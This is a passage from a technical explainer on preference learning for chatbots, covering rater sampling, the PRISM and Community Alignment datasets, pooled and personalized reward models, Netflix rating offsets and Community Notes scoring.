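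For example, if errors range from 0 to 1, *W* is 0.04 and *B* is 0.01, the bound at 95% certainty is 0.27 for ten raters judging 100 examples each. Unlimited examples from those ten raters would barely lower it. The bound falls to 0.024 for 500 raters judging two examples each, and to 0.020 for 1,000 raters judging one each. Barreto and colleagues therefore suggest sampling as many raters as there are examples, although they accept this may not be feasible.

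That advice suits a developer who wants a model to work across the population. The bound doesn't measure how well the model has learned any one rater's taste, and one example is far too few to learn it. In the paper's experiments, the model adapted well to a new user after about 30 examples, but the users were computer-generated and perfectly consistent.

Pooling users' judgements can reduce the number needed from each person. In *One for All* (2022), each user has an ideal point in a space of features, and all users share a way of measuring distance in that space. With ten features, there are 55 shared unknowns and ten more for each user. Finding them means solving a system of equations, which takes at least as many comparisons as there are unknowns. One user alone would need at least 65 comparisons, while 100 users would need at least about 11 each. These minimums assume that each comparison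 reveals exactly how much a user prefers one item to another, so ordinary choices would require more.

### The designs of PRISM and Community Alignment

Two public datasets with individual ratings of chatbots reflect different compromises. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let people discuss whatever they liked in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced Community Alignment, in which many people judged the same responses, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

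| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries | 3,603 residents of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Who chose the prompts | Participants | Researchers for some conversations, participants for others |
| Feedback | A score from 1 to 100 for each response | A choice of one response from four |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
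| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Planned overlap | None | At least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts |

PRISM participants held two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models responded to the opening message, and the participant scored each response with a slider. Unlike a simple choice between responses, scores show how strongly someone prefers one to another, but people may use the scale differently.

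When users choose their own topics, their tastes may be confounded with those topics. Kirk and colleagues found that women and non-binary people discussed gender more often than men did, and that older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people. Even so, 84% of the clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. Some participants also happened to ask almost the same question, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. People still disagreed about the answers when the question was the same. But such coincidences are too few and unplanned to replace deliberate overlap, and demographic mixing doesn't rule out a link between topic and other kinds of taste.

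Community Alignment's common prompts avoid this problem, at least for everyday subjects. The instructions for generating them excluded politics and physical health, so by design people judge the same prompts on travel plans and writing help, but not on the controversies that PRISM sought out. Participants began with these prompts and later wrote their own. They had to judge by personal opinion rather than a company's rules, and they explained their choice for 44% of comparisons.

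The responses also have to differ in ways that people care about. If both answers are always equally long, the developer can't learn from people's choices who prefers short ones. If the longer answer is also always more accurate, the developer can't tell which quality people are rewarding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on responses in which truthfulness and instruction following were increasingly correlated. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, the models' accuracy on responses where the two qualities diverged fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

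Ordinary sampling from chatbots often produces too little variety. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, whose preferences ranged widely from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. The English responses of 21 models clustered around secular and self-expressive values. In 60–80% of cases, four responses from the same model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that emphasized security. For Community Alignment, they therefore asked one model to write several responses at once with diverse values. This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%. In a test judged by another model, fine-tuning on these varied sets steered chatbots towards a chosen value much better than fine-tuning on ordinary samples from all 21 models.

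Deliberately varied responses make individual preferences easier to detect, but they probably also make those preferences seem more important than they are in ordinary use. A developer who measures the variance between users on such responses may therefore overestimate it for a product whose answers are all fairly similar.

Counts of comparisons can also be misleading. Choosing the best of four responses produces three pairs from one decision. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from individual terms in either dataset. Users in their Community Alignment sample had a median of 225 pairs each, but these came from far fewer separate decisions. Their method did recover individual differences in artificial data in which every user judged the same responses.

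### What live feedback adds

Live feedback comes from real questions and costs almost nothing to collect, but users choose when to give it. Suppose 20% of answers disappoint users. If users click thumbs-down on one in 50 of those answers and thumbs-up on one in 400 of the rest, they click on 0.6% of all answers, about the rate in Cider Chat, and two thirds of the clicks are negative. Collecting a million more clicks would not bring that share closer to the true 20%. If experts click more readily than beginners, their tastes will also seem more widely shared than they are.

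The developer can reduce this bias by asking a random sample of users for a judgement and recording who declines. Giving each user equal weight, instead of each click, prevents a few very active users from dominating the estimate of shared preferences, but it can't recover the tastes of people who never respond.

Even users who respond may not be paying attention. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each ordinary user is from their side-by-side choices. An inattentive user with a strong preference and an attentive user with a weak one can produce the same mixture of choices, so the method needs an extra assumption, such as that users in the same group have the same preference probability. But a developer who assumes this will mistake individual taste for inattention. Showing users the same items more than once avoids the problem, because a careful user with unusual tastes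 will still choose consistently.

Even when people have said directly what they want, a system still needs their judgements of actual answers. Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity. Kirk and colleagues found that these ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for choosing a response. They suggest that the conversation, the models or the design of the task may have weakened the correlation. A user who asks for creativity in a settings menu may still prefer plain answers, so a system should record stated preferences separately from judgements of answers.

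If a user's repeat ratings all come from one session, a passing mood can be mistaken for a lasting taste. Suppose lasting differences between people have a variance of 0.25 and moods that last a whole session add 0.15. Estimating the variance between people from pairs of ratings in the same session gives 0.40, because both ratings reflect the same mood. Using pairs from different weeks gives 0.25. A developer who collects both kinds of pairs can estimate the effect of mood from the difference, as long as lasting tastes haven't changed between the sessions.

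Moods can also affect many people in the same way, so averaging their feedback doesn't remove the effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, worry that sustained stress could bias paid raters in this way, for instance by making most of them favour emotionally intense reassurance. Repeating the same questions wouldn't expose the bias if the raters were equally stressed both times. The developer would have to compare judgements made under different conditions, such as before and after a break.

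Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and propose an audit to test it. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from people who review harmful content, and much less comes from those who compare chatbot responses. But vendors may move workers between the two tasks, so strain from one could carry over into the other. Ordinary users could have the same problem if, for example, a service outage annoys everyone on the same afternoon.

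### What simulated users can stand in for

Researchers can have simulated users judge every response as many times as they like, and they know those users' true preferences. Simulated users are therefore useful for checking whether a method can recover individual differences when they exist, and how much data it needs.

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) simulates such users with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user's score for a response is a weighted average of the ten models' scores, with weights drawn at random. A single setting controls how much the users differ. At one extreme each user behaves like a copy of one of the ten models, and at the other nearly all users agree.

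The weighted mixtures produced more disagreement than the common alternative of giving a reward model a description of a person and having it score responses as that person would. With written descriptions, one response won a majority of votes for nearly 90% of prompts, compared with about half for the weighted mixtures. But the researcher chose the setting that produced this disagreement, so it isn't evidence of how much real people disagree. Zollo and colleagues say that their simulated users aren't a high-fidelity depiction of human behaviour.

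The mixtures are also limited because each reward model was trained on many people's pooled preferences, so it already represents a kind of average. When Barreto and colleagues used these ten models as stand-ins for individuals, the models agreed so often that the researchers kept only the examples where at least three disagreed with the majority. Simulated users also don't get tired, lose interest or decide whether to click unless someone programs them to. A developer can use them to test a method and plan how much data to collect, but must estimate the variances from real people.

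### Records to keep

Developers can change a model after collecting feedback, but they usually can't reconstruct who gave it or what else that person saw. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets don't reliably include rater identifiers and usually lack workload, breaks and previous exposure. To keep the split possible, a system should record:

- a random user number that stays the same across sessions, which links a person's judgements without revealing their name;
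- the prompt, who chose it, every response on offer, the order in which they appeared, and the model version (with the probability of showing each response, if the system chose among several);
- whether the user volunteered the feedback or answered a request, and which requests went unanswered;
- the time and session, plus workload, breaks and previous tasks for paid raters;
- which items were deliberate repeats or common questions, with "no preference" stored as an answer and not as missing data.

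Privacy rules may require a company to delete conversations. For star ratings of one kind of answer, it could keep only the number of ratings, their sum and the sum of their squares for each user ID. If users rated comparable answers, these totals are enough to estimate the noise, the variance between users and each user's deviation from the average. However, the company could no longer check whether different users had rated answers on different topics, or distinguish a temporary mood from a lasting preference.

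## Estimating what users share

After collecting feedback, the developer has to decide what should count as a shared preference. Suppose users ask a chatbot how to fix a home router. Programmers make up 60% of users. They and the other 40% would give three possible answers these scores out of ten:

| Answer | Programmers (60%) | Others (40%) | Average | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
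| List of commands | 8 | 1 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Illustrated walkthrough | 4 | 10 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Commands with short explanations | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

The walkthrough has the highest average score. The list of commands wins a majority vote against either alternative. The explained commands are the only answer that both groups score above 5.

The average reflects how strongly people feel only if a point means the same thing to everyone. If a point from the other users reflects half as much feeling as a point from a programmer, the list of commands has the highest adjusted average, at 5.0 against 4.8 and 4.4. A majority vote avoids this problem because it needs only each person's order of preference, but it ignores the fact that the list is nearly useless to 40% of users. A third method, often called bridging, protects the minority by looking for agreement between groups that usually disagree. But the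 developer must first identify the groups, and a very small group could block an answer that almost everyone likes.

### What a pooled reward model learns

A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's choices may leave this decision to the training method without meaning to. Two results from 2023 and 2024 established what such a model learns when users disagree.

Li and colleagues considered a single pair of responses that many people have compared. If the reward model can assign any score to each response, the best fit reproduces the share of people who chose each one. For example, if 60% of people choose the list of commands over the walkthrough, the model scores the list 0.41 higher, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts back into 60%.

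Li and colleagues also proved that the pooled model fits the minority worse than the majority, and that the gap widens as the majority's share of users grows. Suppose a majority group picks one response 90% of the time and a minority group picks it 20% of the time. If the majority makes up 60% of users, the pooled model predicts 62%, which is off by 28 percentage points for the majority and 42 for the minority. If the majority makes up 90%, the model predicts 83%, which is off by 7 points for the majority and 63 for the minority. Li and colleagues accept that assuming uniform preferences may be reasonable for factuality and safety, but not for matters such as style.

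Training the language model on these scores can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. In the standard method, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to

probability before training × e^(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give the list or the walkthrough. With β = 1, the trained model gives the list 60% of the time, matching the vote. With β = 0.1, it gives the list 98% of the time. The reward model still contains the information that 40% of people disagreed, but users hardly ever see the answer those people preferred.

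With more than two responses, one score per response can't always reproduce every vote. In the router example, 60% prefer the list to the explained commands, 60% prefer the explained commands to the walkthrough, and 60% prefer the list to the walkthrough. Scores that matched the first two votes exactly would predict 69% for the third.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how a model trained on pooled feedback combines differing preferences. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is or whether they were judging helpfulness or harmlessness. When raters compare all pairs equally often, the model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats each of the others.

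This is because the best-fitting scores must predict each response's total wins correctly, even if they get individual pairs wrong. The list of commands wins 60% of the time against each alternative, for a total of 1.2. The fitted model predicts about 57% against the explained commands and 63% against the walkthrough, which also adds up to 1.2. The explained commands total 1.0 and the walkthrough 0.8, so the list gets the highest score.

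A Borda count depends on which alternatives people were shown. Suppose the developer adds a second version of the explained commands that everyone likes slightly less than the original. The list still wins 60% of its comparisons, for a total of 1.8 against three alternatives. The original explained commands beat the new version every time, which raises their total to 2.0, the highest score, even though no user has changed their mind and 60% still prefer the list. A chatbot that generates many similar answers for comparison could change its estimate of the shared preference in this way.

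Shirali and colleagues later proved that no training method can recover the average score from the same anonymous choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, so that a wide range would indicate disagreement. The developer could then favour responses that score well even at the low end of their range, which comes closer to bridging. But choices alone don't determine the scale of the range, so the developer would also need judgements of single responses.

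### Averages corrected for severe and generous raters

Recommender systems usually define shared preference as an average, corrected for how generously each person rates. The Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009, made one version of this well known. Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, call it a baseline predictor:

predicted rating = overall mean + user offset + film offset

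In the earlier example, *Titanic* had a film offset of +0.5 stars and Joe, the critical viewer, had a user offset of −0.3. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) gives a simple way to estimate these offsets. A film's offset is calculated first, by adding up how far each of its ratings is above or below the overall mean, then dividing by the number of ratings plus 25. A user's offset is calculated next, by adding up how far each of their ratings is above or below the overall mean plus that film's offset, then dividing by the number of ratings plus 10.

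Suppose the overall mean is 3.6 stars and 75 people give a film an average of 4.4. The film's offset is 75 × 0.8 / (75 + 25) = 0.6. A new viewer has rated ten other films, on average half a star below the overall mean plus each film's offset, so the viewer's offset is 10 × −0.5 / (10 + 10) = −0.25. The predicted rating is 3.6 + 0.6 − 0.25 = 3.95 stars.

The added 25 and 10 shrink offsets that are based on few ratings. If only three people had rated the film and their ratings averaged 4.4, its offset would have been 0.09 instead of 0.6. The shrinkage rule would set these constants to the noise variance divided by the variance between films or between users. Koren instead chose the values that best predicted ratings held out of training.

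Working out film offsets first prevents viewers who choose good films from seeming generous. It doesn't correct a film's offset for the severity of the people who rated it, so a film that attracts harsh critics will seem worse than it is. A more accurate method estimates both sets of offsets at once by minimizing

sum of squared prediction errors + λ × (sum of squared user offsets + sum of squared film offsets)

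The second part is a penalty that shrinks the offsets, with strength λ. On the Netflix data, the fitted offsets had a standard deviation of 0.41 stars for users and 0.48 for films, so differences in users' generosity were nearly as large as differences between films.

| Prediction | Typical error (stars) | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean for every rating | 1.130 | – |
| Each user's average | 1.065 | 11% |
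| Each film's average | 1.053 | 13% |
| Mean plus both offsets | 0.980 | 25% |
| Cinematch, Netflix's own system | 0.951 | 29% |
| Target for the grand prize | 0.856 | 43% |

The errors for the simple averages come from lecture slides by Althoff (2021), and the others come from Koren and Bell. The two offsets account for nearly three fifths of the reduction that the prize required, though they contain no information about what kinds of films a person likes. Only the film offset is a shared preference, so a system with good accuracy from the sum of the two may mostly have learned which users give high scores.

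Film offsets also depend on who chooses to rate each film. Koren found that they varied with how many films a person rated on the same day. Letting the offsets vary over time had reduced the typical error to 0.956, and accounting for this effect reduced it further to 0.928, better than Cinematch. Koren's explanation is that people who rate many films at once do so long after seeing them. Those who loved a popular film remember it and rate it, while those who disliked it have forgotten it, so its average rises. Most of the gain disappeared once the model included individual tastes, which fits this explanation because those tastes predict who would have remembered the film fondly. Users can be similarly selective about which chatbot answers they click on.

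### How Community Notes measures agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, adds a term to the Netflix sum and so arrives at a different definition of shared. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and others rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the prediction as

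rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The intercepts are offsets like those in the Netflix model. Each viewpoint is a number, positive on one side of the main disagreement and negative on the other. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their viewpoints is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The model estimates raters' positions from who agrees with whom, so nobody labels them by their politics. According to the explainer *Community Notes by X*, the scale corresponds roughly to left and right.

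A note's score is its intercept, which measures the support that viewpoint doesn't explain. The model penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as viewpoints, with weights of 0.15 and 0.03, to keep partisan support out of the score. When either could explain a high rating, the explanation with the smallest penalty attributes it mostly to viewpoint.

To illustrate the effect with a simplified calculation, suppose that 100 raters would normally give 0.5, that they are all at +1 or −1 on the viewpoint scale, and that the penalties apply at every rating.

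| Ratings of the note | Share who rate it helpful | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from one side, all helpful | 100% | 0.08 |
| 80 helpful from one side, 20 not helpful from the other | 80% | 0.01 |
| 50 from each side, 70% of each helpful | 70% | 0.17 |
| 50 from each side, all helpful | 100% | 0.43 |

A note with 80% support scores lower than one with 70% because viewpoint explains nearly all of the first note's support. Reducing the penalty on intercepts to 0.03 would triple the score in the top row to 0.25, even though nobody from the other side had rated that note.

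According to Alimohammadi and colleagues, X publishes a note when the note's intercept reaches 0.40 and labels it "Not Helpful" below −0.05. Notes in between need more ratings. The explainer lists further safeguards. A note needs at least five ratings, and its viewpoint must be between −0.5 and 0.5. X fits the model several times with artificial extreme ratings added and uses a low estimate of the intercept, so that a few more votes would be unlikely to reverse the decision. It also fits the model in two rounds, and the second round excludes raters whose votes disagreed too often with the outcome of the first.

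X revises these rules often. According to its documentation, updated in March 2025, X holds every note for at least 30 minutes after it qualifies, and for up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will later lose its status. Since that update, the longer wait ends early if the prediction changes. X later announced a check against coordinated voting, which looks for notes that would qualify but score significantly lower among randomly sampled raters. Random sampling also helps with the selection problem in the film ratings, because the sampled raters didn't seek out the note.

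A chatbot developer can't copy the method directly, because a note may collect hundreds of ratings while most chatbot answers have only one reader. The developer would have to score something that recurs, such as short answers to technical questions, or show the same answers to many people.

### Giving some raters more weight

The standard model accounts for each rater's generosity and viewpoint, then gives all raters equal weight in judging a note. Two studies from 2026 propose unequal weights but define a reliable rater differently.

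*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) multiplies the note intercept by a number for each rater, called quality sensitivity. A value of 1 gives the standard model. A rater whose votes rise and fall strongly with the notes' estimated quality gets a higher value, and one whose votes are unrelated to quality gets a value near 0. The model estimates the notes' quality and the raters' sensitivity in turn, shrinking sensitivity towards 1 for raters who have rated few notes.

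They fitted the model to 45 million ratings of about 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The median rater's weight hardly changed. The lowest 1% of raters had less than half the standard weight, and the highest 1% had at least 1.45 times the standard weight. To check whether sensitivity was a lasting trait, they estimated it separately from two halves of each person's ratings. The two estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50. Most chatbot users give far less feedback than that, so a developer could estimate such weights only for the most active.

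The new model predicted unseen ratings slightly better, with 2.6% less squared error. Its larger benefit was that it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to estimate a note's quality as accurately as the standard model. However, Goyal and colleagues measured this accuracy by comparing each model with its own later estimates, so a model whose estimates quickly settled on the wrong value would also score well.

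Their theory suggests that the saving from better weights should be smaller. With equal weights, the number of ratings needed rises by a factor of

1 + variance of sensitivity / (average sensitivity)²

If half the raters had a sensitivity of 1.5 and the other half 0.5, equal weights would require 25% more ratings. The weights in the fitted model vary much less, so by this formula equal weights would require only a few per cent more. Shrinkage may hide some of the real variation, but the rest of the reported saving probably has another cause.

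A more direct test uses artificial data, in which the true quality of every note is known. Weighting raters unequally reduced the error from 0.107 to 0.101 when all raters were responding to quality, and from 0.194 to 0.143 when 30% were voting by viewpoint alone, at random, or the same way every time. Unequal weights therefore help mainly when many raters aren't judging quality.

Alimohammadi and colleagues worry that rewarding agreement changes how people vote. In September 2022, Community Notes introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a rater's votes match the eventual outcome and falls when they don't. New contributors need a high enough score before they can write notes.

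They found that the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% in the months before to 36.2% in the months after, and that those who remained were closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between a rater's votes and the votes their viewpoint would predict fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of posts with a note that was eventually rated helpful rose less on controversial topics (from 6% to 13%) than on other topics (from 6% to 20%).

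Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as minority raters voting strategically to match the expected result. The evidence is observational, and X relaxed its definition of "helpful" around the same time. Raters who had become less partisan would also have moved towards the centre, so we can't tell from the data whether people were hiding their views or judging more fairly. Still, a developer who pays or promotes raters for agreeing with each other may create some of the consensus the system then measures.

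Their alternative gives more weight to people whose ratings the model can predict accurately. It fits the standard model, measures the variance of the model's errors for each rater, and then refits the model with each rating weighted by the inverse of that variance. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority keeps their influence, as long as their viewpoint explains the disagreement. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this reduced the average error in predictions one week ahead by 5.7% and the median error by 28.0%.

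Goyal and colleagues had considered the same kind of weighting and rejected it. Partisans who always support their own side are easy to predict, and so are people who mark every note helpful, but their ratings don't show which notes are better. In their data, Goyal and colleagues found that the weighting favored raters with more extreme viewpoints. The gap between the two improvements Alimohammadi and colleagues report fits this objection. If the method mainly improved predictions for people who were already predictable, the median would fall much more than the average.

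Quality sensitivity has the opposite weakness. If an expert notices a mistake that other raters on both sides miss, the expert's votes conflict with the note's estimated quality, so the expert's weight falls. Goyal and colleagues argue that the weight will recover once others discover the mistake and the estimate changes, but if others never discover it, the system treats the expert as unreliable. Some notes with independently verified answers would help decide between the two methods. Matters of taste have no such answers, and a low weight could simply mean that a user has unusual tastes.

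### Slow decisions, coordinated votes and a single viewpoint scale

Reaching agreement across viewpoints takes time. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and the appearance of a helpful note. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 10% of the widely seen false claims in its sample received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* gives a median of about six hours to reach a verdict, which probably excludes the time before anyone wrote a note. It counted 908 ratings per successful note among notes written by people, and 304 among those written by AI.

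X has responded by showing some users early previews of notes that already have strong support from different perspectives. It also began testing a new scoring method in November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly. These changes are meant to show notes sooner, but X also delays notes with a compulsory 30-minute wait, which it introduced because some notes appeared briefly and then lost their status.

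Coordinated groups can also target notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that urged its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful. The note had already qualified, but lost its status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused this. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another. New accounts are especially useful to such campaigns because the model puts raters with no history at the centre of the viewpoint scale, so their votes seem independent of either side.

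Goyal and colleagues tested their weights by simulating attacks by 100 groups of established raters, each voting down highly rated notes from the other side. The weights reduced the damage to the notes' scores by 8–39%, depending on group size. But attackers could build a good reputation by rating honestly and then use it against a few chosen notes. X's check against randomly sampled raters should be harder to defeat, because a group can't choose who is in the sample.

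The most basic criticism is of the definition itself. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, using data on political positions in 13 countries. The viewpoint scale captured the main political divide in each country, and the notes that appeared were those with support from both sides. Accurate notes on divisive subjects, including four national elections, were therefore less likely to appear. Changing the weights wouldn't solve this, because a system that requires support from both sides can't publish notes on which they disagree. That may be a serious failing in a fact-checker, but it may be what a developer wants for a chatbot's style, since a preference on which groups disagree is a poor basis for changing everyone's answers.

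A single scale can also miss disagreements that don't follow the main divide. If left and right both contain experts and beginners, a note full of jargon could seem to have broad support while most beginners on both sides find it useless. Goyal and colleagues defend using one scale on the grounds that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in US congressional votes, and that most people rate too few notes to support more. In their own tests, adding a second dimension to the standard model reduced the squared error on unseen ratings from 0.082 to 0.071, a much bigger improvement than reweighting raters. But scores based on only ten ratings became less stable, and their squared difference from later estimates rose from 0.82 to 0.96. By 160 ratings, the two-dimensional model was slightly more stable. A developer could therefore start with one scale for new kinds of answer and add another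 as feedback accumulates.

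## Modelling how each user differs

Community Notes describes each rater's viewpoint with a single number. Personalized reward models describe each user with several numbers, because people's tastes in chatbot answers differ in more than one way.

### Shared directions and individual weights

Before a reward model produces a score, it turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, often with 4,096 entries. Hardly any users give enough feedback to learn 4,096 coefficients for each of them, so reward factorization learns a few directions from everyone's feedback. Each direction is a set of 4,096 coefficients that converts the embedding into one score, such as how brief or how formal the response is. Users differ only in how much weight they put on each score.

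With Eldagla and colleagues' split into a population term and a user deviation, the user's reward for a response is the sum, over all directions, of

(population weight + user's deviation) × response's score on that direction

Suppose there are two directions, brevity and formality. A short, casual answer about descaling a kettle scores 2 points higher on brevity than a long, formal one, and 1 point lower on formality. With population weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the short answer's reward is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8 higher, so a user with those weights again has a 69% chance of choosing it. Maya likes brevity more than most people do and dislikes formality, while Tom likes long, formal answers.

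| | Weight on brevity | Weight on formality | Short answer's lead | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Maya | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 | 1.8 | 86% |
| Tom | 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | −1.3 | 21% |

With eight directions and 1,000 users, the system learns roughly 41,000 numbers instead of 4.1 million. Learning the directions and weights together is hard, because each depends on the other and training can settle on a poor solution. Once the directions are fixed, finding a new user's weights is an ordinary logistic regression with few unknowns.

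Eldagla and colleagues penalize large population weights and large deviations separately. The penalty on deviations is a form of shrinkage, so a user who has given no feedback has a deviation of zero and therefore the population's reward.

The directions aren't unique. If the developer replaced brevity and formality with their sum and their difference, Tom's weights of −0.4 and 0.5 would become 0.05 and −0.45, and every prediction would stay the same. A fitted direction therefore may not match any quality people have a name for. If the developer retrains the directions, weights saved under the old ones no longer apply.

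### Why weights need both signs

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to one. With a single direction, every user's weight must then be 1. If that direction is brevity, the model can't represent Tom, who dislikes the short answers that most others like.

Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 simulated users who often had opposite preferences. With one direction, LoRe correctly predicted 50.9% of unseen choices, about as well as guessing, while a model that allowed negative weights predicted 89.0%. With two directions, LoRe predicted 88.8% because it could learn a direction and its opposite. It could then put most of Maya's weight on brevity and most of Tom's on length.

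In general, non-negative weights need at least one more direction than signed weights to cover the same range of tastes. They also limit how strong a taste can be. If Maya's weight on brevity is *p* and her weight on its opposite is 1 − *p*, the net weight is 2*p* − 1, which must lie between −1 and 1.

### Fitting weights for a new user

LoRe learns its directions from one set of users, then keeps them fixed and fits only the weights for each new user. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) do much the same in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, but allow negative weights. Their method, PReF, starts from a table of users' choices between paired responses, with many of the pairs shared across users. Training from a random start gave erratic results, so they first apply singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the few patterns that explain most of a table,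 and then adjust the result to fit the users' choices. PRISM has too little overlap between participants for this, so they had language models simulate the participants and add judgements until each prompt had 50.

PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new user. After each answer, it calculates which combination of weights is least certain and generates two responses that differ along it. If Maya's answers already show that she likes brevity, the next two responses might be equally short, one formal and one casual. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

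PReF has no population term and shrinks a new user's weights towards zero. In the kettle example, it would initially predict that the new user has no preference between the two answers, even though the population leans towards the short one. A developer could avoid this by shrinking the weights towards the population weights instead.

Barreto and colleagues call their directions reward features. They learn them from many raters, freeze them, and fit new coefficients for each newcomer. They also took an ordinary reward model, trained on choices without user labels, and refitted only its last layer to each person. This was no better than not personalizing at all. A model trained on pooled choices has little reason to keep track of a quality that half of users like and half dislike, so the training data should include user labels from the start. (Ten examples per person may also have been too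 few to refit a whole layer.)

### Describing users by prototypes

In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) score responses by how close they are to the user's ideal point, as in *One for All*. But each ideal point is now a weighted average of a few prototypes that all users share.

Suppose that only length matters and the prototypes are 50 words and 350 words. A user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 has an ideal length of 80 words, so answers of 20 and 140 words are equally bad. A weight on brevity can't represent this, because it always makes shorter answers better. The model can start a new user at the average of all existing users and adjust from there as they give feedback.

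PAL's weights can't be negative either, so nobody's ideal length can be above 350 words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method won't work for newcomers whose tastes fall outside the range of the prototypes. They also prove, for a simplified version, that the number of judgements needed from each user grows with the number of prototypes, not with the length of the embedding. But this requires enough users to learn the shared part, and the number of users needed grows with the square of the embedding's length.

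### Keeping track of uncertainty about the user

The methods so far produce a single estimate of each user's weights, whether it comes from three judgements or three hundred. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), Poddar, Wan and colleagues instead estimate a distribution for each user. Their method, VPL, trains an encoder network that takes a few of a user's past choices and produces a mean and variance for each number in a short code. The reward model takes this code as an extra input. Training applies a form of shrinkage by penalizing codes that are far from a prior common to all users.

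The penalty can also remove the differences the method is supposed to learn. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows cases where VPL gave indistinguishable codes to users with different preferences, a failure known as posterior collapse.

VPL's rewards can also differ widely in scale between users, which makes it harder to train one language model for all of them. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each reward with the probability that the user would prefer the response to other responses in the data, so every user's rewards lie between 0 and 1.

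Variational reward factorization combines this kind of encoder with shared directions. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The encoder estimates the user's position and a variance from each past choice, then averages the estimates, giving more weight to those with lower variance. If one choice gives an estimate of 1 with a variance of 1, and another gives 0 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 0.8, with a variance of 0.8. The system then compares the user with several shared preference types and gives the closest types the most weight. These weights are non-negative and add up to one, as in LoRe.

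If the types disagree about a pair of responses, the method moves its prediction towards 50%. Suppose a user has equal weight on two types, and one gives the first response a lead of 4 while the other gives it none. The average lead is 2, which would normally mean an 88% chance that the user prefers the first response. The method reduces the lead to about 1.25 and predicts 78%. On PRISM, its predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 8.4 for a pooled model.

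### Results on simulated and real users

Most of the impressive results come from simulated users. Unless otherwise marked in the table, each result is the share of unseen choices that the method predicted correctly.

| Method | Users | Judgements per user | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 1,000 simulated (PersonalLLM) | 9 | 93.3% | Pooled model: 86.4% |
| LoRe | 20 real (Reddit summaries) | 50 | 66.7% | Pooled model: 64.3% |
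| LoRe | 643 real (PRISM) | About 4 | 71.0% | Pooled model: 61.0% |
| PReF | Simulated, with two traits each | 10 | Responses beat the original model's 83% of the time | VPL: 80% |
| PReF | 28 real volunteers | 15 | Responses beat GPT-4o's 67% of the time | No difference would be 50% |
| Reward features | 500 simulated | 10 | About 70% | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, shown the same examples: about 50% |
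| PAL | Simulated, preferring long or short summaries | 10 | 91.6% | Li and colleagues' method: 55.3% |
| VPL | 2 simulated (UltraFeedback) | 2–8 | 74.8% | Pooled model: 49.8% |

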